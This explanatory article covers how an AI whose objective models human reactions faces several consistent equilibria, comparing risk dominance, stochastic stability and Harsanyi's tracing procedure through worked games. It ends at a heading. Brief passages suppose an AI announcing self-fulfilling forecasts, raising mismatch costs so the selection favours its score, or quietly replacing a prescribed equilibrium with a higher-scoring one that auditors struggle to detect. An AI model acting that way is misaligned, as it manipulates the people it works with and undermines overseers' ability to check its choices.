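# Equilibrium selection when an AI objective depends on modeled human responses

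## How an objective that contains a model of people can have several consistent answers

In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, equilibrium selection is the problem of determining which of several stable outcomes the players will reach. Economists have long known the problem from bank runs and the choice of technical standards. It also arises in the design of AI systems that can't evaluate a plan without a human model, the part of the system that predicts what people will do in a given situation. Examples include a car that merges into traffic, a program that publishes election forecasts, and a household robot that should leave its users able to pursue their own goals. If people in turn decide what to do by guessing what the system will do, more than one combination of guesses and behavior may be consistent. A precise objective can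 then still leave open what the AI will do.

An economist who only wants to describe human behavior can stop after reporting that any of the outcomes might occur. Caspar Oesterheld, who works on cooperation between AI systems, pointed out in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan that AI developers can't stop there, because they must eventually choose a learning scheme. That scheme will lead to some outcome, even if nobody considered which one.

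### The project game

A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan of action and may involve chance ("choose A with probability 0.8"). In the project game, an AI and a person each prepare half of a joint project and choose a format for their half, A or B, without seeing the other's choice. Halves in different formats are worthless. The AI's payoff is the score its objective assigns to the result.

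| | Person chooses A | Person chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| AI chooses A | AI 10, person 1 | AI 0, person 0 |
| AI chooses B | AI 0, person 0 | AI 4, person 4 |

A player's best response is the action that gives them the highest payoff, given what they expect the others to do. If the AI expects the person to choose A, its best response is A, and if it expects B, its best response is B. The same holds for the person. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Both players choosing A is an equilibrium, because either player's payoff would fall to 0 if they switched alone. Both choosing B is an equilibrium for the same reason.

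Neither equilibrium is better for both players, since the AI scores 6 points more in A than in B and the person scores 3 fewer. In *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play*, Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2020) studied tasks that a robot and a human perform side by side, and found several equilibria like these, where one side can gain only at the other's expense.

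The project game has a third equilibrium, in which the AI chooses A with probability 4/5 and the person chooses A with probability 2/7. Each player is then indifferent between the formats, so neither gains by switching. The formats clash 63 percent of the time, and the expected payoffs are about 2.9 for the AI and 0.8 for the person. Both players do worse than in either of the other two equilibria.

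Real people do not always choose what pays most. This is commonly modeled with the logit response, which makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(λ × its expected payoff). The rationality parameter λ sets how strongly choice follows payoff, from random choice at 0 to best response at infinity. If a person thinks the AI is equally likely to choose either format, A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 2. They then choose B half of the time at λ = 0, about 82 percent of the time at λ = 1, and about 99 percent at λ = 3.

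### What people react to

The simplest human models treat people's behavior as fixed. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) describes the traditional method in robotics as "predict then plan", in which the robot predicts the human's actions and holds that prediction constant while it plans its own. In the project game, an AI whose human model gives B a probability of 0.9 expects 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 from B and 10 × 0.1 = 1 from the alternative, so it chooses B. The people in such a model may still think about the machine. One of the driving models in *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (2021) contains a driver who believes the robot car will keep a constant velocity and plans accordingly. The robot's plan cannot change that belief, so the planner still treats the driver's behavior as fixed. According to *Driving is a Game*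 (2025), planners that use fixed predictions tend to drive too cautiously because they cannot represent mutual adaptation.

In other models, people react to what the AI has done or committed to do. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) covers a driving model in which the person takes the robot's plan as given and computes a best response to it. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first, anticipating the follower's response. If the AI can visibly commit to format A before the person chooses, the person will choose A too, because that gives them 1 rather than 0, and the AI will get 10. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) uses a weaker version that requires no commitment, assuming that people adapt to the robot's observable past behavior rather than best-respond to its policy,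 which they can't observe.

An objective can have several consistent answers when people react to what they expect the AI to do, or to what it announces about them. In a laboratory experiment in *MultiNash-PF* (2024), a human and a robot exchanged positions in a room. They could both yield to their right or both to their left, and each choice made sense only if the other party made the same one. The robot computed both equilibria in advance and compared the human's path with each. The human's choice was not yet clear from the path two seconds into the ten-second exchange, but it was clear by four seconds.

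A little notation shows what is different here. Write h for people's behavior, π for the AI's policy (the rule that turns what it knows, including its forecast of people, into action) and J(π, h) for the score that the objective assigns to the two together. If behavior is fixed, h is a constant and J depends on π alone. If people react to a commitment, h = F(π) for some reaction F, and each policy still has one score. But if people react to what they expect of the AI, and the AI acts on a prediction of people, then behavior depends on a prediction of that same behavior:

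h = F(π, h)

A solution is a fixed point, meaning behavior that stays the same once everyone has responded to it. When the equation has several solutions, J(π, h) has one score for each. Suppose the AI's policy in the project game is to choose the best response to the forecast. If the forecast is A, the AI chooses A, and if the person sees this coming, they choose A too. A forecast of B works the same way. The policy therefore has scores of 10 and 4, plus 20/7 for the mixed equilibrium if the AI breaks its tie in the right proportions. The instruction to maximize J is incomplete without a rule for picking h.

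A commitment by the AI does not always remove the loop. Depositors who read a bank's announced withdrawal rules react to one another as well as to the rules, so h can appear on both sides of the equation even when π is fixed. Removing the loop completely requires a stronger assumption. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) assumes that the people in its human model have fixed beliefs about one another, so the robot can compute human behavior before it computes its own policy. The paper makes this assumption partly to avoid non-unique equilibria.

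Commitment and expectation can give different answers even when each gives only one. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, illustrate this with a forecast that shifts the outcome toward what it predicts. With illustrative numbers in their formulas, an event has a 70 percent chance if the forecast is 50 percent, and each additional percentage point in the forecast raises that chance by a fifth of a point. The self-consistent forecast, one that is still correct after people have read it and reacted, is 75 percent. A forecaster who commits first and wants the smallest average squared error should announce 83 percent, although the event will then occur only 77 percent of the time. Exaggerating reduces the average error because it makes the outcome less uncertain.

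### Why a solution exists

Suppose an AI publishes a forecast x of the share of a large group that will adopt format A, and people read it before they choose. The share who then adopt A is F(x). The forecast is self-consistent if F(x) = x, which is where the graph of F meets the diagonal. Since shares lie between 0 and 1, the graph starts on or above the diagonal at x = 0 and ends on or below it at x = 1, so if it has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to any finite number of dimensions by showing that every continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself has a fixed point.

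In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, used the theorem to argue against the view that social scientists could never make correct public predictions because people would react to them. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this argument requires the forecaster to know the whole reaction curve, including how much people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, limited the argument further by showing that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

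If the outcome jumps as the forecast changes, there can be no consistent forecast. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) discusses a case in which the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. No forecast is right, and a forecaster who keeps correcting the last error alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Cutoffs can produce such jumps in practice. If a school gives extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold, the real chance changes abruptly at that threshold. Farina and Perdomo restore a stable solution by letting the forecaster randomize over several models. Mixed strategies do the same in games, where best responses jump from one action to another. Logit responses are continuous, so they avoid the problem.

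### When there is only one

Brouwer's theorem does not determine how many fixed points there are. The usual tool for that is Banach's theorem, which applies to maps that shrink distances, meaning that for some constant c below 1, the distance between F(x) and F(y) is at most c times the distance between x and y. Such a map has exactly one fixed point. If there were two, the map would leave the distance between them unchanged, but it has to shrink that distance. Applying the map repeatedly also leads to the fixed point from any start. The solution is therefore unique if behavior always changes by less than the forecast does, so that a ten-point rise in the forecast moves behavior by less than ten points.

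Perdomo and colleagues apply this to a lender that repeatedly retrains its model of default risk. Each model affects the data used to train the next one, because borrowers with a high predicted risk are charged a high interest rate, which makes them more likely to default. Retraining converges to a single stable model if εβ/γ is below 1, where ε measures how far the data move when the model changes and β/γ depends on the shape of the loss function. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that past this threshold, finding a stable model is in general as hard as computing equilibria of arbitrary games, for which an efficient algorithm is unlikely.

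Weak reactions guarantee a single consistent answer, but strong reactions can also produce just one. Drivers who read that a road will be crowded avoid it, so the reaction curve slopes downward. A continuous falling curve meets the diagonal, where the outcome matches the prediction, exactly once, however steep it is. If the curve is steep, though, repeated adjustment may swing back and forth without settling. Depositors who read that others will withdraw their money want to withdraw too. Palacio-Vera calls people like the drivers "hermits" and people like the depositors "trackers". Only trackers can produce several solutions, at least in this one-dimensional picture.

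Let the group that chooses between formats consist of trackers. Each person gets a payoff of x from A and 1 − x from B, where x is the published forecast, and responds by the logit rule:

F(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(2x − 1)))

For λ below 2, the curve is shallow and meets the diagonal only at x = 1/2. At λ = 4, it is S-shaped and meets the diagonal three times, near 2 percent, at 50 percent and near 98 percent. All three are correct forecasts, but repeated adjustment moves away from the middle one and toward one of the outer two. From a starting point of 55 percent, successive rounds of reaction give roughly 60, 69, 82 and 93 percent, approaching 98 percent. From 45 percent, the process falls toward 2 percent. The midpoint is a tipping point between two basins of attraction, which are the sets of starting points that lead to each outer fixed point. The curve's slope is 2 at the midpoint, so each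 round doubles a small deviation, while at the outer points the slope is about 0.16, so small deviations shrink.

This is a version of a standard model of social influence by the economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf, which has either one equilibrium or three. *Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions* (Volpe, 2026) extends that model to groups that imitate some people and set themselves apart from others. The number of equilibria is almost always odd, and whenever two or more are stable, at least one other is unstable. The groups may also disagree about which equilibrium is best. In Volpe's example, two groups would each benefit from a medical treatment, but each prefers to differ from the other. If that preference is strong enough, most of the first group takes the treatment in one equilibrium and most of the second does in another. Each group is better off in the equilibrium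 where most of its own members take the treatment.

### Unpredictability and exploitable choice

Having several solutions causes two separate problems. One is that the AI's behavior is unpredictable, because it depends on a random seed, a solver or a starting point that nobody chose for its consequences. Suppose a programmer looks for an equilibrium of the project game by repeated best response, starting from the guess that each player picks A half of the time. If the code updates the AI first, A is worth 5 to the AI and B is worth 2, so the AI moves to A and the person follows. If the code updates the person first, A is worth 0.5 to the person and B is worth 2, so the person moves to B and the AI follows. If the code updates both at once, the AI moves to A and the person moves to B, and they then swap choices in every round without ever matching. The three runs have the same payoffs and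 initial guess, and differ only in when each player is updated.

The other problem is that the choice can be exploited, because whoever controls the selection controls the outcome. A designer who prefers the 10 can write the update order that produces it. An AI that publishes a forecast of the joint choice can announce A, and the forecast will come true if the person believes it. The person can also influence the selection by persistently picking B while the system gathers data. The human model then learns to predict B, and from then on B is the AI's best response. Some designs deliberately leave the choice to people. In *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (2020), the humans settle on an equilibrium, and the robot has to infer which one and adapt to it.

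Making the AI predictable and preventing anyone from choosing the equilibrium may require different remedies. A fixed and published selection rule makes the AI predictable, but different rules lead to different equilibria of the project game, so the choice of rule is worth 6 points to the AI and 3 to the person. If a fair coin is tossed in public instead, nobody chooses the equilibrium, but nobody can tell which format the AI will use until the coin lands.

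## Risk dominance as a rule for choosing an equilibrium

The best-known selection rules compare the equilibria themselves, either by what they pay or by how risky it is to rely on them. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who later shared a Nobel prize in economics, set out both comparisons in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. The two can point in opposite directions, and the standard illustration is the stag hunt, named after a passage in Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, uses these payoffs, with the first hunter's listed first:

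| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| First hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| First hunts hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

It is an equilibrium for both hunters to go for the stag, and also for both to go for hare. An equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player more, so stag payoff-dominates hare. But a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, while one who hunts hare gets at least 2. If the other hunter goes for the stag with probability q, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4q and hunting hare 2 + q, so stag is the better choice only when q is above 2/3. Hare is the risk-dominant equilibrium, which is roughly the one players would settle on if they knew that one of the two would occur but not which.

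van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, make the risk vivid with a bet. You win $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet, and lose $90,000 if they decline. Both accepting is an equilibrium and the best outcome for both, but the authors believe many people would hesitate even if the two could talk beforehand.

### The product test

In a game with two players and two actions, the test for risk dominance multiplies the losses that each player would incur by deviating alone from an equilibrium. The equilibrium with the larger product risk-dominates the other. In the stag hunt, a hunter who deviates alone from the stag equilibrium loses 4 − 3 = 1, and one who deviates alone from the hare equilibrium loses 2 − 0 = 2. The products are 1 for stag and 4 for hare, so hare risk-dominates stag.

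In the project game, the AI would lose 10 if it alone left A, and the person would lose 1 if they alone left it, so the product of the losses is 10. For B, each would lose 4 by leaving alone, so the product is 16. B risk-dominates A because its product is larger. Payoff dominance doesn't select either one, because the AI does better in A and the person does better in B.

The reason for multiplying is geometric. In a square with the probability that the AI chooses A on one side and the probability that the person chooses A on the other, each point is a pair of expectations the players might start from. A is the best response for both players where the AI's probability is above 4/5 and the person's is above 2/7, a rectangle that covers 1/5 × 5/7 = 5/35 of the square. The rectangle for B covers 4/5 × 2/7 = 8/35. These areas are in the same ratio as 10 to 16. In the other 22/35 of the square,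 one player's first response is A and the other's is B.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Global Games* (2024) gives the common shorthand that the risk-dominant action is roughly the best response to a uniform belief. This works for the stag hunt, where both hunters face the same payoffs, but fails in the project game, where a uniform belief leads the AI to choose A and the person to choose B.

Harsanyi and Selten also derived the test from four axioms. The first requires every comparison to produce a winner or a tie. The second requires a tie if the game is symmetric and the players prefer opposite equilibria. The third allows the result to depend only on which actions are best responses to which expectations. The fourth says that making an equilibrium more attractive to one player must not count against it. The axioms are reasonable, but someone who doubts the rule can doubt them too. Two quite different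 models also lead to risk dominance without assuming it, which makes the case for it stronger.

### Small doubts about the payoffs

In a global game, each player knows the payoffs only through a private, slightly inaccurate signal. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) proved that in games with two players and two actions, as the signals' error shrinks to zero, repeatedly ruling out dominated strategies leaves only the risk-dominant equilibrium. A strategy is dominated if another one does better whatever the other players do.

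van Damme works through an example. Let the hare be worth x if both hunters go after hares and x + 1 to a hunter who does so alone, so that the table above is the case x = 2. Beforehand, the hunters consider every value between −1 and 4 equally likely. Each then sees x with a small private error, say at most 0.1 in either direction.

1. A hunter who sees a value above 3 hunts hare, which is then expected to pay more whatever the other does.
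2. Now take a hunter who sees exactly 3. The other hunter is as likely to have seen a higher value as a lower one, and with a higher value would hunt hare. The chance that the other hunts stag is therefore at most one half. At even odds the stag is worth 2 and the hare 3.5, so this hunter chooses hare as well, and so does one who sees slightly less than 3.
3. That lowers the cutoff above which everyone hunts hare, and the argument applies again at the new cutoff c. At even odds the stag is still worth 2 and the hare is worth c + 0.5, so the cutoff keeps falling until it reaches 1.5.
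4. Below 0, the stag is better whatever the other does. The same reasoning pushes this lower cutoff up until it also reaches 1.5.

A hunter who sees a value above 1.5 hunts hare, and one who sees a value below 1.5 hunts stag. The product test gives the same answer, since x² exceeds (3 − x)² when x is above 1.5.

When x is 2, both hunters know that it is well below 3. They also know that hunting stag together is an equilibrium and would give them twice as much. But they lack common knowledge, which requires that everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. A hunter who sees 2 must consider that the other may have seen 2.2, and that a hunter who saw 2.2 would have to consider a signal of 2.4. The chain eventually reaches values at which hare is the only sensible choice.

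The result needs two conditions that an AI designer can't take for granted. First, players must consider it possible that the payoffs are extreme enough to make an action dominant. If the AI and the person are both certain that mismatched halves are worthless and that matching on A gives both of them something, A is the better choice against a partner who is sure to choose A. B then can't be dominant, and the elimination can't start in B's favor. For it to start, they must see some chance that a half in format B is useful by itself. Second, the players' uncertainty must concern something they share. Van Damme and Carlsson contrast their model with one in which each hunter has a small, independent chance of running into a tempting hare. In that model, hunting stag together and hunting hare both remain equilibria, so adding the uncertainty doesn't narrow the choice to one equilibrium. They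 think the choice between the models depends on the situation.

### Rare mistakes over many rounds

The other derivation assumes much less reasoning by the players. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), people play a coordination game repeatedly with changing partners. They choose a best response to an incomplete record of past play and occasionally make mistakes. When mistakes are very rare, the population typically spends almost all of its time in one equilibrium, called stochastically stable. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion using an evolutionary model with ongoing mutations. In two-player, two-action games, both models select the risk-dominant equilibrium.

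A later version of the model suits the project game because the two sides belong to separate groups. In *Social Coordination and Social Change* (Young, 1996), each member of one group meets a member of the other in every round and responds to what the other group did in the round before. Suppose there are 35 AIs and 35 people, all using A. If seven of the AIs choose B by mistake, the people see A used only four fifths of the time, and B becomes as good for them as A. They can then switch, and the AIs will follow. The way out of B that takes the fewest mistakes is for ten of the 35 people to choose A, which gives the AIs reason to switch. Since leaving B takes more mistakes than leaving A, B is stochastically stable.

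Three extra mistakes make a large difference when mistakes are rare. If each player errs independently in 1 percent of rounds, seven or more of the 35 AIs will err together in about one round in 19 million, and ten or more of the people will do so in about one in 700 billion. But the rarity of these joint errors also weakens the argument, because a population that starts in A will probably stay there for millions of rounds, far longer than most AI systems are in use.

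The result also depends on who makes the mistakes. If the AIs never depart from their best response, only people's mistakes can move the population. It then takes 25 people choosing B to dislodge A, but still only ten choosing A to dislodge B, so the stable equilibrium becomes A, which the AIs' objective scores higher. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) discusses the general result, by the economists James Bergin and Barton Lipman, that any of the stable states can be selected if the mistake rates are chosen suitably.

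With equal mistake rates, the process favors compromises. Young gives the example of a couple deciding who controls property. Sole ownership gives the owner a payoff of 5 and the other partner 1, while joint ownership gives each partner 3. All three arrangements are equilibria with the same total payoff, but only joint ownership is stochastically stable. A partner who gets only 1 readily switches once a few people on the other side deviate. In the project game, the person is in that position under A.

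### Payoff dominance first, and then not at all

Neither derivation gives weight to the fact that both hunters would be better off with the stag. Harsanyi and Selten nevertheless ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance in 1988, so their theory selects stag. They assumed that rational players can rely on one another to be collectively rational.

The difficulty is to explain where that trust comes from. The obvious answer is that the hunters could talk, but the game theorist Robert Aumann showed why talk might not help. A hunter who plans to hunt hare still prefers the other to hunt stag, because that pays 3 rather than 2. Both kinds of hunter would therefore promise to hunt stag, and the promise carries no information. Harsanyi and Selten conceded in the postscript to their book that payoff dominance has to be built into the definition of rationality from the start if it is to count.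 (The project game is different. A player who intends to use B gains nothing by making the other expect A, so an announcement there can be believed.)

Harsanyi later changed his mind, and in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995) he measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, then uses this to estimate how probable each equilibrium is. The solution is the most probable equilibrium. Van Damme explains that the new theory compares the riskiness of all the equilibria together instead of in pairs, and that Harsanyi proposes not to compare their payoffs.

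The reversal leaves a designer to choose between two rules that each have a drawback. An AI that follows payoff dominance would hunt stag even though its partner may not trust it enough to do the same, while an AI that follows risk dominance would hunt hare even if its partner were ready to cooperate.

### Why the total payoff does not count

The product test selects B in the project game, even though the two players receive 11 between them in A and only 8 in B. This follows from the axiom that only best responses matter. If a designer multiplies all the AI's scores by 100, the totals become 1,001 in A and 404 in B, but the products become 1,000 and 1,600, so the test still selects B. This is useful when one player is an AI, because the score that an objective assigns has no natural unit in common with a person's welfare, and a designer can't change the selection by scaling up the score.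 Individuals in Young's model also never compare their utilities with anyone else's, although their payoffs affect how quickly each group adjusts.

Because of the same axiom, the rule does not count benefits that one player's choice gives the other. Suppose the person receives an extra 5 whenever the AI uses format A, whichever format the person chooses. Both on A now gives payoffs of (10, 6), and both on B still gives (4, 4). But the person gets 5 by choosing B against an AI that uses A, and so still loses only 1 by leaving the A equilibrium. The loss from leaving B is still 4. The products remain 10 for A and 16 for B, so the rule selects B even though both players would do better on A.

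### Changing the cost of a mismatch

Payoffs that nobody receives in either equilibrium can decide which one risk dominance selects, so anyone who can change those payoffs may be able to change the selection. Suppose the AI's designer makes the person lose 2 whenever the formats differ, for instance by requiring the person to redo the work.

| | Person chooses A | Person chooses B |
|---|---|---|
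| AI chooses A | AI 10, person 1 | AI 0, person −2 |
| AI chooses B | AI 0, person −2 | AI 4, person 4 |

The person would now lose 3 by leaving A and 6 by leaving B. The AI's losses are still 10 and 4. The products are 10 × 3 = 30 for A and 4 × 6 = 24 for B, so A becomes risk-dominant. Any penalty above 1 would make A risk-dominant. If both players follow the rule, nobody incurs the penalty, but the AI gets the format it scores higher. Stochastic stability also shifts from B to A, because a third of the AIs must now err before people abandon A, up from a fifth, while two sevenths of the people must still err before AIs abandon B.

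A penalty on the AI would only strengthen B. The AI does better when it has less to lose. If it can salvage 3 points from a mismatch, its losses fall to 7 in A and 1 in B, the products become 7 and 4, and A wins again. Bargaining also usually favors the side that would lose less if no deal were reached. Harsanyi and Selten intended the resemblance, since they wanted their theory to reproduce John Nash's bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The person can benefit from a fallback too. If theirs is worth 0.6 and the AI's is worth 3, the products are 2.8 for A and 3.4 for B, so B wins.

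Even without manipulation, the AI has to apply the test to estimated payoffs. If the AI's model overestimates the person's payoff from A as 1.7 instead of 1, the product for A rises from 10 to 17, which exceeds B's 16, and the AI chooses A. The person knows the true payoff and chooses B, so both get nothing even though they applied the same published rule correctly.

### More players and more actions

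With two players, several ways of measuring risk agree. They come apart as soon as there are three. van Damme and Carlsson compare them on larger stag hunts, including the case in which the stag is worth 1 to each hunter if everyone joins in and nothing otherwise, while a hare is worth x for certain. Each method selects the stag only if x is below some cutoff:

| Method | 2 hunters | 3 hunters | 10 hunters |
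|---|---|---|---|
| Product of losses, applied to any pair of hunters | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Harsanyi and Selten's general definition | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Global game | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Best response if each of the others tosses a fair coin | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.002 |

The methods differ in what a hunter assumes about the others. In the global game, a hunter at the cutoff considers every number of cooperating partners equally likely, so in a group of n hunters the chance that all the partners cooperate is 1/n. If the hunter instead assumes that each partner tosses a separate coin, that chance halves with each additional hunter. Comparing products of losses selects the same equilibrium whatever the size of the group, which is hard to accept when a single defector can ruin the hunt. With three hunters and a hare worth 0.35, the global game and the coin tosses select hare, while the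 other two methods, including the product of losses, select stag.

Frankel, Morris and Pauzner's *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* studies games with any number of players and actions in which a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the rest. One outcome survives as the noise in players' signals vanishes, but which one may depend on the details of the noise. A designer who chooses the noise may therefore be able to choose the outcome. For games with many players and two actions, Maruta and Okada (2009) found that the depth of a basin of attraction matters as well as its size, and that more than one equilibrium can be stochastically stable.

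Even with two players, risk dominance can fail to select an equilibrium when there are more than two actions, because it compares equilibria in pairs and the comparisons can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Shin, Rob and Morris, 1995) gives a stricter criterion that applies to games with many actions. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's action is a best response whenever that player assigns a probability of at least p to the others playing their equilibrium actions. In symmetric two-action games, an equilibrium is risk dominant if it is p-dominant for some p below one half, but a larger game may have no equilibrium that meets this standard. For example, in Young's property game, joint ownership is guaranteed to be a best response only for a player who is at least 5/8 sure that the partner will propose it, and sole ownership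 requires 5/6.

*An axiomatic theory of a risk dominance measure for bipolar games* (Selten, 1995) extends the rule in a different way, but it requires eleven axioms and covers only games with two actions per player and a restricted form of payoffs. The general definition in the 1988 book, which produced the second row of the table, starts from a first guess about how everyone will play and adjusts it step by step until it becomes an equilibrium.

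## The tracing procedure, which moves from a first guess to one equilibrium

Game theorists call the first guess about everyone's play the prior. It gives a probability for every action of every player, and all the players share it. Harsanyi published the tracing procedure, which turns a prior into an equilibrium, in 1975, and it became the core of the 1988 theory with Selten. The procedure gives each player an artificial payoff that depends on a number t between 0 and 1:

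(1 − t) × (payoff against the prior) + t × (payoff against the others' actual play)

At t = 0, each player chooses a best response to the prior, like a robot that predicts first and then plans. At t = 1, the prior has no weight and the players play the original game. Each value of t in between defines another game with at least one equilibrium, and the procedure follows a connected path of these equilibria from t = 0 to t = 1. It selects the equilibrium at the end of the path as the solution.

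The players don't actually play the intermediate games. Herings and van den Elzen (1998), in *Computation of the Nash Equilibrium Selected by the Tracing Procedure*, describe these games as steps in the players' reasoning. The players choose best replies to their initial beliefs, notice that the replies don't match those beliefs, and keep revising their beliefs until the two agree.

### The project game from different priors

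Suppose the prior gives each player an even chance of choosing A. As before, the AI's best response is A (5 against 2) and the person's is B (2 against 0.5), so the path starts at a mismatch.

As t rises, both players put more weight on what the other is actually doing. The AI's payoff from A is 5(1 − t), because the person isn't choosing A, while its payoff from B is 2(1 − t) + 4t. The two are equal at t = 3/7. The person gets 0.5(1 − t) + t from A and 2(1 − t) from B, which are equal only at t = 3/5. The AI therefore switches to B before the person would switch to A. After that the person has even more reason to stay with B, so both players use B until t = 1.

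The AI switches away from A, although it starts with the stronger preference, because its advantage reaches zero first. That advantage starts at 3 points and shrinks by 7 points per unit of t, while the person's advantage from B starts at 1.5 points and shrinks by 2.5 per unit.

If the prior probability of A is p for both players, the AI's turning point is at t = (7p − 2)/(7p) and the person's is at t = (4 − 5p)/(5 − 5p). The AI's turning point comes first if p is below 10/17 (about 0.588).

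| Prior probability of A | Choices at t = 0 | Who switches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/7 | Both B | Nobody | B |
| 2/7 to 10/17 | AI A, person B | AI | B |
| 10/17 to 4/5 | AI A, person B | Person | A |
| Above 4/5 | Both A | Nobody | A |

With the same objective, payoffs and procedure, a prior of 58 percent leads to B and a prior of 59 percent leads to A.

### Harsanyi and Selten's own prior

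Harsanyi and Selten give a rule for setting the prior. To compare two equilibria, they assume that each player expects the other to choose A with some probability z, and that an observer who doesn't know z considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The AI chooses A if its z is above 2/7, which has probability 5/7. The person chooses A only if their z is above 4/5, which has probability 1/5. The prior is therefore a 5/7 chance that the AI chooses A and a 1/5 chance that the person does.

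Against this prior, the AI expects 10 × 1/5 = 2 from A and 4 × 4/5 = 3.2 from B. The person expects 5/7 from A and 8/7 from B. Both choose B at t = 0, and neither ever has a reason to switch. For each player, the expected payoffs from A and B are in the ratio 10 to 16. The products of losses have the same ratio, so in games of this size the procedure selects the same equilibrium as the product test.

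With more players the two can disagree, as they did in the three-hunter stag hunt. Let x be the value of a hare when the stag is worth 1. Harsanyi and Selten let each hunter expect the other two to hunt the stag together with probability z. A hunter then goes for the stag if z is above x, so each hunter's prior probability of hunting the stag is 1 − x. A hunter responding to that prior needs both of the others to join in, which happens with probability (1 − x)². This exceeds x, making the stag the better choice, only if x is below 0.38.

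When pairwise comparisons produce a tie or a cycle, the theory averages the strategies of the equilibria still in contention, uses the average as a new prior, and applies the tracing procedure again.

### When the path is unique

A path from the prior to at least one equilibrium always exists. Herings and Peeters (2006), in *Homotopy Methods to Compute Equilibria in Game Theory*, report that this path is unique for almost all combinations of a game and a prior, meaning that a randomly drawn combination has zero probability of being an exception. The project game has an exception at p = 10/17, where both players reach their turning points together at t = 18/35 and the path splits into branches that lead to all three equilibria, including the mixed one.

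Exceptions are more common in practice than this suggests, because people don't write down payoffs at random. Herings and Peeters point out that ties are usual in games that describe a sequence of moves and also occur easily in economic models, where payoffs reflect an underlying structure.

Harsanyi's logarithmic version handles the exceptions by adding a term to each player's payoff. The term is η(1 − t) times the sum of the logarithms of that player's action probabilities, where η is a small positive number. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so players give every action some probability until t reaches 1, which smooths out the corners and forks. Harsanyi showed that this version always has exactly one solution, and that it agrees with the linear version whenever the linear version has only one. At p = 10/17 it leads to A, provided all the logarithms have equal weight.

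The agreement depends on η being very small. In the project game with a prior of 1/2, the path ends at B if η is 0.3 but at A if η is 0.5. A programmer who increases η to make the path easier to compute can therefore change the outcome. In *The Logarithmic Stochastic Tracing Procedure*, Eibelshäuser, Klockmann and colleagues use a term of the same form for games that move between states over time.

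### Equilibria that do not survive small mistakes

Suppose the players in the project game each got zero when both chose B. Both choosing B would still be an equilibrium. But if there were any chance that the other player would choose A by mistake, A would be the better choice. A perfect equilibrium is one that still makes sense when every player has a very small probability of taking any action by mistake.

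In two-player games without ties, tracing finds a perfect equilibrium if the prior gives every action a positive probability. The prior then serves as the mistakes, because some of it remains in the players' beliefs until the end. This argument fails with three or more players, because under the artificial payoff formula each player expects the others either to all follow the prior or to all follow their plans, while real mistakes would be independent.

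Cao and Dang (2022), in *A variant of Harsanyi's tracing procedures to select a perfect equilibrium*, therefore let each player respond to a mix of the others' strategies and a prior that gives every action some probability. They prove that, for any number of players, a smooth path leads from a unique starting point to a perfect equilibrium. *A Sequence-Form Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Method for Computing Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (2025) extends both versions of tracing to games with a sequence of moves. These variants rule out some unreasonable equilibria, but they can't rule out A or B in the project game, because both are perfect.

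### Following the path can be very hard

A published prior and a published procedure determine the AI's choice, but that choice may still be impossible to work out in practice. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani proved in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (2010) that finding the equilibrium selected by tracing is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. The result holds even with two players and the kind of starting game Harsanyi and Selten prescribe.

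Part of the difficulty is that the path can fold back, so that following it means lowering t for a while before raising it again. Goldberg and colleagues constructed cases in which the number of reversals grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The folds also make it less convincing to describe the path as players gradually giving up their first guess, since they would sometimes have to move back toward it.

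Checking the answer is hard too. Anyone can quickly verify that a proposed outcome is an equilibrium, but no known short proof shows that it is the one at the end of this path. An auditor who suspects that an AI has replaced the prescribed equilibrium with one that scores higher on its objective may have to repeat the whole computation. These difficulties are worst cases, though, and don't arise in a game with a handful of actions.

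### A path that starts from random play

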